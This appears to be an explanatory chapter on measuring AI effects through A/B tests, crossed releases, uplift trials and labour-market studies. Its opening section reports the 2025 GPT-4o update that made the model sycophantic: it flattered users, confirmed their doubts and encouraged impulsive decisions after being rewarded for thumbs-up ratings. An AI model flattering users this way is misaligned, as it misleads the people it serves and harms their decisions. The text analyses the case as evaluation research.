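Companies can answer some questions about deployment only by giving a new version to real users. They do this with an A/B test, in which a random group of users receives the new version and the others keep the old one. Both groups make ordinary requests, so the comparison avoids the artificial features of a test prompt. But random assignment can't separate the effects of changes released together, such as the new training and new prompt in the refusal example.

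In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

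The combined version of the update also passed its tests. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI released the same bundle of changes that it had A/B tested, so the test wasn't confounded in the usual sense and could give a fair estimate of how the update affected the outcomes it measured. But those outcomes, such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between two answers, can improve *because* a model is sycophantic, and OpenAI's release tests didn't measure sycophancy. Using thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge it made the problem worse, since a model that has learned to please users will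 get good ratings from them.

If the A/B test had measured sycophancy, it could have given OpenAI a reason not to release the update, but it couldn't have shown which change was responsible. OpenAI's first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI suggested in a longer account that several changes may each have contributed, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the A/B test couldn't confirm it.

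Withdrawing the update wouldn't have settled the question either, because it removed all the changes together. OpenAI had also rewritten the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began restoring the old model on Monday. If complaints fell on Tuesday, nobody could tell from the dates alone how much the new prompt had helped.

### Staged and crossed releases

Suppose a company is considering two changes, a reward based on user feedback and a memory of past conversations. It trains one model with the new reward and one without, then offers each with memory on and off. It assigns users to the four versions at random and has reviewers check 1,000 conversations from each for sycophancy. These invented figures show the share of sycophantic conversations:

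| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward | 5% | 6% |
| New reward | 7% | 16% |

An A/B test of the full update would show an increase from 5% to 16%, a difference of 11 points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 13.6). The company would know that the update causes a problem and would probably cancel both changes.

Testing each change separately would miss the problem. The new reward alone adds 2 points (−0.1 to 4.1) and memory alone adds 1 (−1.0 to 3.0), so neither effect is statistically significant. Adding the two estimates gives an expected 8% for the full update. The actual figure is 8 points higher (4.6 to 11.4) because the two changes interact, which only a test of the combination can reveal.

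Comparing all four versions gives the company more choices. Sycophancy falls to 6% with memory but not the new reward, and to 7% with the new reward but not memory. Both rates are close to the old version's 5%, so the company can keep whichever change its users value more.

A staged release adds the changes one after another. As with the training and the prompt in the refusal example, each change's apparent effect depends on the order. Memory would seem to cause 9 of the 11 points if it were added second, but only 1 if it were added first. The company learns when the problem appeared and can stop before the harmful combination reaches everyone, but it can't treat the last change as the only cause.

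Each stage also needs its own randomly chosen comparison group. If everyone receives the new reward in March and memory in April, the difference between the two months will also include any change in what users ask about. Keeping a random 5% of users on the previous version avoids this. Leaving the same users on that version for several months also lets the company detect effects that take time to appear, such as growing emotional reliance on the assistant.

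Crossed releases have practical limits, because every combination of training changes needs a separately trained model. A feature that the company can switch off for some users, as it often can with memory, is much easier to cross. The company could therefore release training changes together when it has little reason to think they will interact, and use the full crossed design only for those that might affect the same behaviour. In OpenAI's case, the thumbs-up reward would have been an obvious candidate for the full design, because the company already knew that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

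OpenAI planned to let some users volunteer for an early "alpha" version of future updates. Volunteers can find problems that nobody thought to measure, but they may use the assistant more than other people, or for different purposes. The company should therefore assign volunteers at random to the new or old version, without telling them which they have, and compare the two groups.

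## Comparing work done with and without AI

To measure how much an AI system helps its users, researchers give it to some people and compare their results with those of people who work without it. Tests of the model on its own don't show this. Uplift is what people achieve with the system beyond what they would achieve with the tools they already have.

The size of the uplift depends on what the baseline group can use. Suppose four similar groups of beginners try to repair a dishwasher:

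| What the group can use | Share who succeed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Internet search | 40% |
| Internet search and last year's model | 52% |
| Internet search and the new model | 55% |

The new model adds 45 points over no help, 15 over internet search and 3 over last year's model. The 45-point gain matters little in practice, because hardly anyone with a broken dishwasher would otherwise work without any help. The 15-point gain measures how much the model helps people who can already search the web. A company deciding whether to release the new model should look at the 3-point gain, if last year's model will stay available.

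However, a baseline that changes with every release can hide a large total increase. If a company releases ten models and each adds 3 points over the previous one, no single release looks important, but together they add 30 points. A company worried about dangerous skills therefore also needs a fixed baseline.

The groups can also differ in more than their tools. If only the AI group takes a class on writing prompts, the class becomes part of the treatment. If only the AI group can keep working at home, extra time may explain its success. Motivation is harder to control, because people know whether they have a chatbot. Those who hoped for one and didn't get it may give up early or use one secretly. Psychologists face the same difficulty with active controls.

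### Novices in a laboratory

Companies and governments worry that language models could help untrained people acquire dangerous biological skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether they can. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

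The design dealt with most of the obvious side factors:

| Side factor | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Training | Gave everyone the same four-hour course on using language models, before assigning the arms |
| Time | Gave both arms 39 four-hour sessions and banned study at home |
| Help from other people | Blocked email and chat, and allowed no posting on forums |
| AI in the baseline arm | Blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results |
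| Scoring | Hid each participant's arm from the assessors |

Participants couldn't be blinded, but both arms reported similar effort and frustration, and only four people in the internet arm admitted to occasional AI use. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of access to the models for novices who have taken a short course in using them and have a fully equipped laboratory. It doesn't cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. The models also ran without their safety classifiers, so the result doesn't estimate the effect of the public products.

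The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with the models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). One more success in the model group would have made the rates almost equal. The ratio of the rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

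The trial was so imprecise because the tasks were much harder than its designers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rate seen in the internet arm, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is better evidence than the count of nine people who finished the core sequence, and it makes a very large effect of these models unlikely. But the interval also includes no effect and a somewhat lower success rate with AI, and the analysis deserves less trust than one registered in advance because the researchers chose it after the trial.

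The most favourable single result has a similar weakness. On one task, 68.8% of the people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059 in a one-sided test). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant. But people attended or missed sessions after they had been randomly assigned, and this analysis left out 13 people from one arm and 12 from the other. Although those numbers are nearly equal, people who gave up with a chatbot may differ from people who gave up without one.

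The trial can't show what effect later models would have. The treatment changed even during the trial, with participants receiving GPT-5 in the sixth week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last. Several newer generations have followed, and people have had more practice at using them. More accurate models should help a lot if the novices were held back by wrong answers they couldn't recognise, but better text may help less if they lacked manual skill. Both arms named YouTube as their most useful resource, which may point to manual skill.

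A repeat of the trial with a 2026 model would differ from the original in its participants, its laboratory and perhaps its tasks, as well as in the model. A better design would run three arms side by side: the internet alone, the internet with a mid-2025 model, and the internet with a current one. Because so few people finished the original trial, the tasks would also have to be easier or the groups much larger.

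### Developers who won't work without AI

Software developers are easier to study because they finish many tasks, and a researcher can randomise each one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers, 16 of them according to Fortune. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Every developer therefore worked both with and without AI, which keeps differences in skill between developers from confounding the comparison.

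Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut it by 20%, so people's own impressions appear to be a poor substitute for a measured baseline.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably increased refusals. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer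 avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours with or without AI, and two take 2 hours with it and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will find no saving. That result would be correct for the submitted tasks, because METR randomised them after submission, but it would underestimate the saving across all ten.

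Dropping tasks *after* assignment causes a different problem, because the two arms no longer contain similar tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. Suppose half the tasks take 4 hours without AI and half take 12, and AI halves both times. The averages are 8 hours without AI and 4 with it. If developers abandon half of the long tasks assigned without AI, the average for the finished tasks in that arm falls to 6.7 hours, and AI appears to save 40% of the time instead of 50%.

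METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds. The selection does bias them downward, but other problems could bias them in either direction. Some developers produced work of different quality with AI, and some did other things while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

The change from 19% slower to 18% faster also can't be attributed to AI progress alone, because the pay, the tasks and the developers' willingness to work without AI changed between the trials, even for the ten developers who were in both. METR thinks a real improvement is likely, mostly based on talking to the developers, but calls its data very weak evidence of how large it is.

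METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might keep the enthusiasts in. If METR set the tasks, developers couldn't hold any back, but the work would be less like their own. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce the problem of held-back tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. The estimate would also be less precise, because METR would be randomising 57 people instead of more than 800 tasks.

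### A company that asked for twice the output

A company's own records include the AI enthusiasts missing from METR's study. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they completed each month. By April 2026, active developers were writing an average of 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

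This increase of 109% can't be the effect of AI tools alone. The company introduced Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, at about the time it set the target. Everyone received the target on the same day, so its direct effect can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed across the company that month. Comparing AI users with non-users is no better, because the early adopters were already far more productive before they had AI.

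He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Economists call this difference-in-differences, and LaLonde's comparison of earnings growth used the same idea. If an adopter goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while similar colleagues go from 20 to 24, the adopter's output has risen by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so the estimated effect is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, or a 25% increase. The method assumes that the adopter's output would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the colleagues' output.

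The answer depends heavily on which colleagues serve as the baseline:

| Comparison | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Before and after adoption, with one adjustment for the period after the target | 42% |
| The same, adjusting for every calendar month | 22% |
| Against developers who had not yet adopted AI, two methods | 14% and 18% |

Neither figure in the last row is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these two methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to calendar time. They may be right, but by then few developers hadn't adopted AI, and those few may have differed from the rest.

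The main estimate from He and colleagues is a 46% increase in output at the level of AI use in April 2026. About 12% comes from the jump when a developer starts using AI. The rest comes from an association between output and the amount of AI-written code a developer has accumulated. Causation could partly run the other way, since developers who produce more code also accumulate more AI-written code. The researchers accept this and rely on the association more for the direction of the effect than for its size.

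They also tested whether new models had caused jumps in output. As a placebo test, they added a fictitious release in August 2025, when no model came out, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The developers' growing use of AI, the release of new models and the passage of time were all correlated.

There is fair evidence that the extra pull requests were real work. The median one grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't simply cutting their work into smaller pieces, and the change at the date of the target was small. But the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. He and colleagues count such changes as part of the effect of adopting AI, which is reasonable for a company that will allow them. A company that requires human review of every pull request might see a smaller gain.

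The company could have learned more by giving the tools to teams in a random order. To separate the effect of the tools from that of the target, it would have needed four groups of teams, given the tools, the target, both or neither. Few executives would want to keep a target secret from half their staff, but staggering the introduction of the tools takes little extra effort.

### The dispute over young workers' jobs

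Nobody can randomise AI across a whole economy, so its effect on employment is harder still to isolate. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for several million American workers to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, a rating of how far language models could do or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

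Workers over 30 show no comparable gap. This counts against explanations that would affect everyone in an occupation, such as a fall in demand for its services. But it doesn't show that AI is the cause, because remote work could also harm beginners most, since they need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, which are both harder at a distance.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that much of what researchers attribute to AI is an effect of remote work. The two affect largely the same occupations, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Software developers rank near the top for exposure to both, and electricians near the bottom. The paper uses data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When AI and remote work are analysed separately, high exposure to either predicts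 a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When both are in the same regression, the estimate for remote work hardly changes, while the one for AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

They support this with a test of what employers actually did. Among firms matched on their exposure to both AI and remote work, those that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors. They couldn't run the same test for AI because there is no equally broad record of which firms adopted it.

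Brynjolfsson and colleagues had also adjusted for remote work, with a different result. These are their estimates of how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth. The intervals follow from the published standard errors:

| Held equal across occupations | Gap in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
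| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to 1.3 |
| Both of these and exposure to interest rates | −8.0 | −19.2 to 3.2 |

Remote work accounts for little of the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that education may be part of how AI has its effect, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge that schools teach. If so, adjusting for education removes some of the effect. If graduates' jobs suffered for another reason, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, the adjustment is right. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present all these figures as descriptions, not as effects of AI.

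Other evidence does favour AI as the explanation. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, which remote work wouldn't obviously explain. The gap has also kept widening into 2026, long after the move to remote work. But the size of the gap may be specific to the firms in the payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in those data and 2.2 points in a national survey, with an interval from −5.5 to 1.1, although changes in the survey's weights may explain some of the difference.

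Timing hasn't resolved the matter either. The New York Fed notes that unemployment among young people began to rise before AI spread widely. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the relative decline in junior hiring to early 2022, several months before ChatGPT, but Lambert and Schindler themselves describe a break in late 2022. The economist Nick Bloom, quoted in Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI*, adds the lockdowns as a third possible cause and warns against confusing the damage they did with the longer-run effect of remote work.

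Pay offers a separate test. In a study summarised by Temple University (2026), the economist Joshua Mask finds that new workers earn less in occupations exposed to remote work, but he finds no consistent harm in those exposed to AI. This fits Lambert and Schindler's account, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little change in base pay.

One objection to Lambert and Schindler is that they may have measured AI exposure less accurately than remote work. A regression tends to attribute an effect to whichever of two related factors is better measured. Suppose remote work has no effect, AI's true effect is 1, and a quarter of the variation in the AI measure is noise. If the two measures have a correlation of 0.77, a regression that includes both would give estimates of 0.55 for remote work and 0.45 for AI. But the estimate for remote work alone would be 0.89, so adding AI would reduce it by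 more than a third, whereas Lambert and Schindler's estimate barely moved. It would take much more noise to produce their pattern, and their own simulations lead to the same conclusion.

The two teams' comparisons also differ in several ways at once. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records and define juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and job advertisements and define juniors mainly by job level. The studies cover different countries and years. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires, so the method alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The next step would be to vary the remaining differences one at a time, starting with the definition of a junior.

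The most informative occupations are high in AI exposure and low in suitability for remote work, or the reverse. Bank tellers and receptionists are exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, while lawyers and family therapists can work from home but are less exposed to AI. If AI is responsible, employment growth should slow for young tellers but not for young therapists. Among jobs that can't be done from home, Brynjolfsson and colleagues do find slower employment growth for young workers in those more exposed to AI. This is probably their best evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation, but few occupations fit either pattern, and tellers and therapists differ in many other ways.

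Changes within firms would be more convincing evidence. If remote work caused the fall in junior hiring, hiring should recover more at firms that bring their staff back to the office than at similar firms that don't. If AI caused it, junior hiring should fall after a firm adopts AI, whether or not its staff work from home. Researchers would need records of both changes for the same firms, and would still have to ask why each firm made them.

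Even those records might not show how much of the decline came from each cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt AI later. If remote work led firms to adopt AI, comparing firms with equal AI use would leave out the part of remote work's effect that came through AI.
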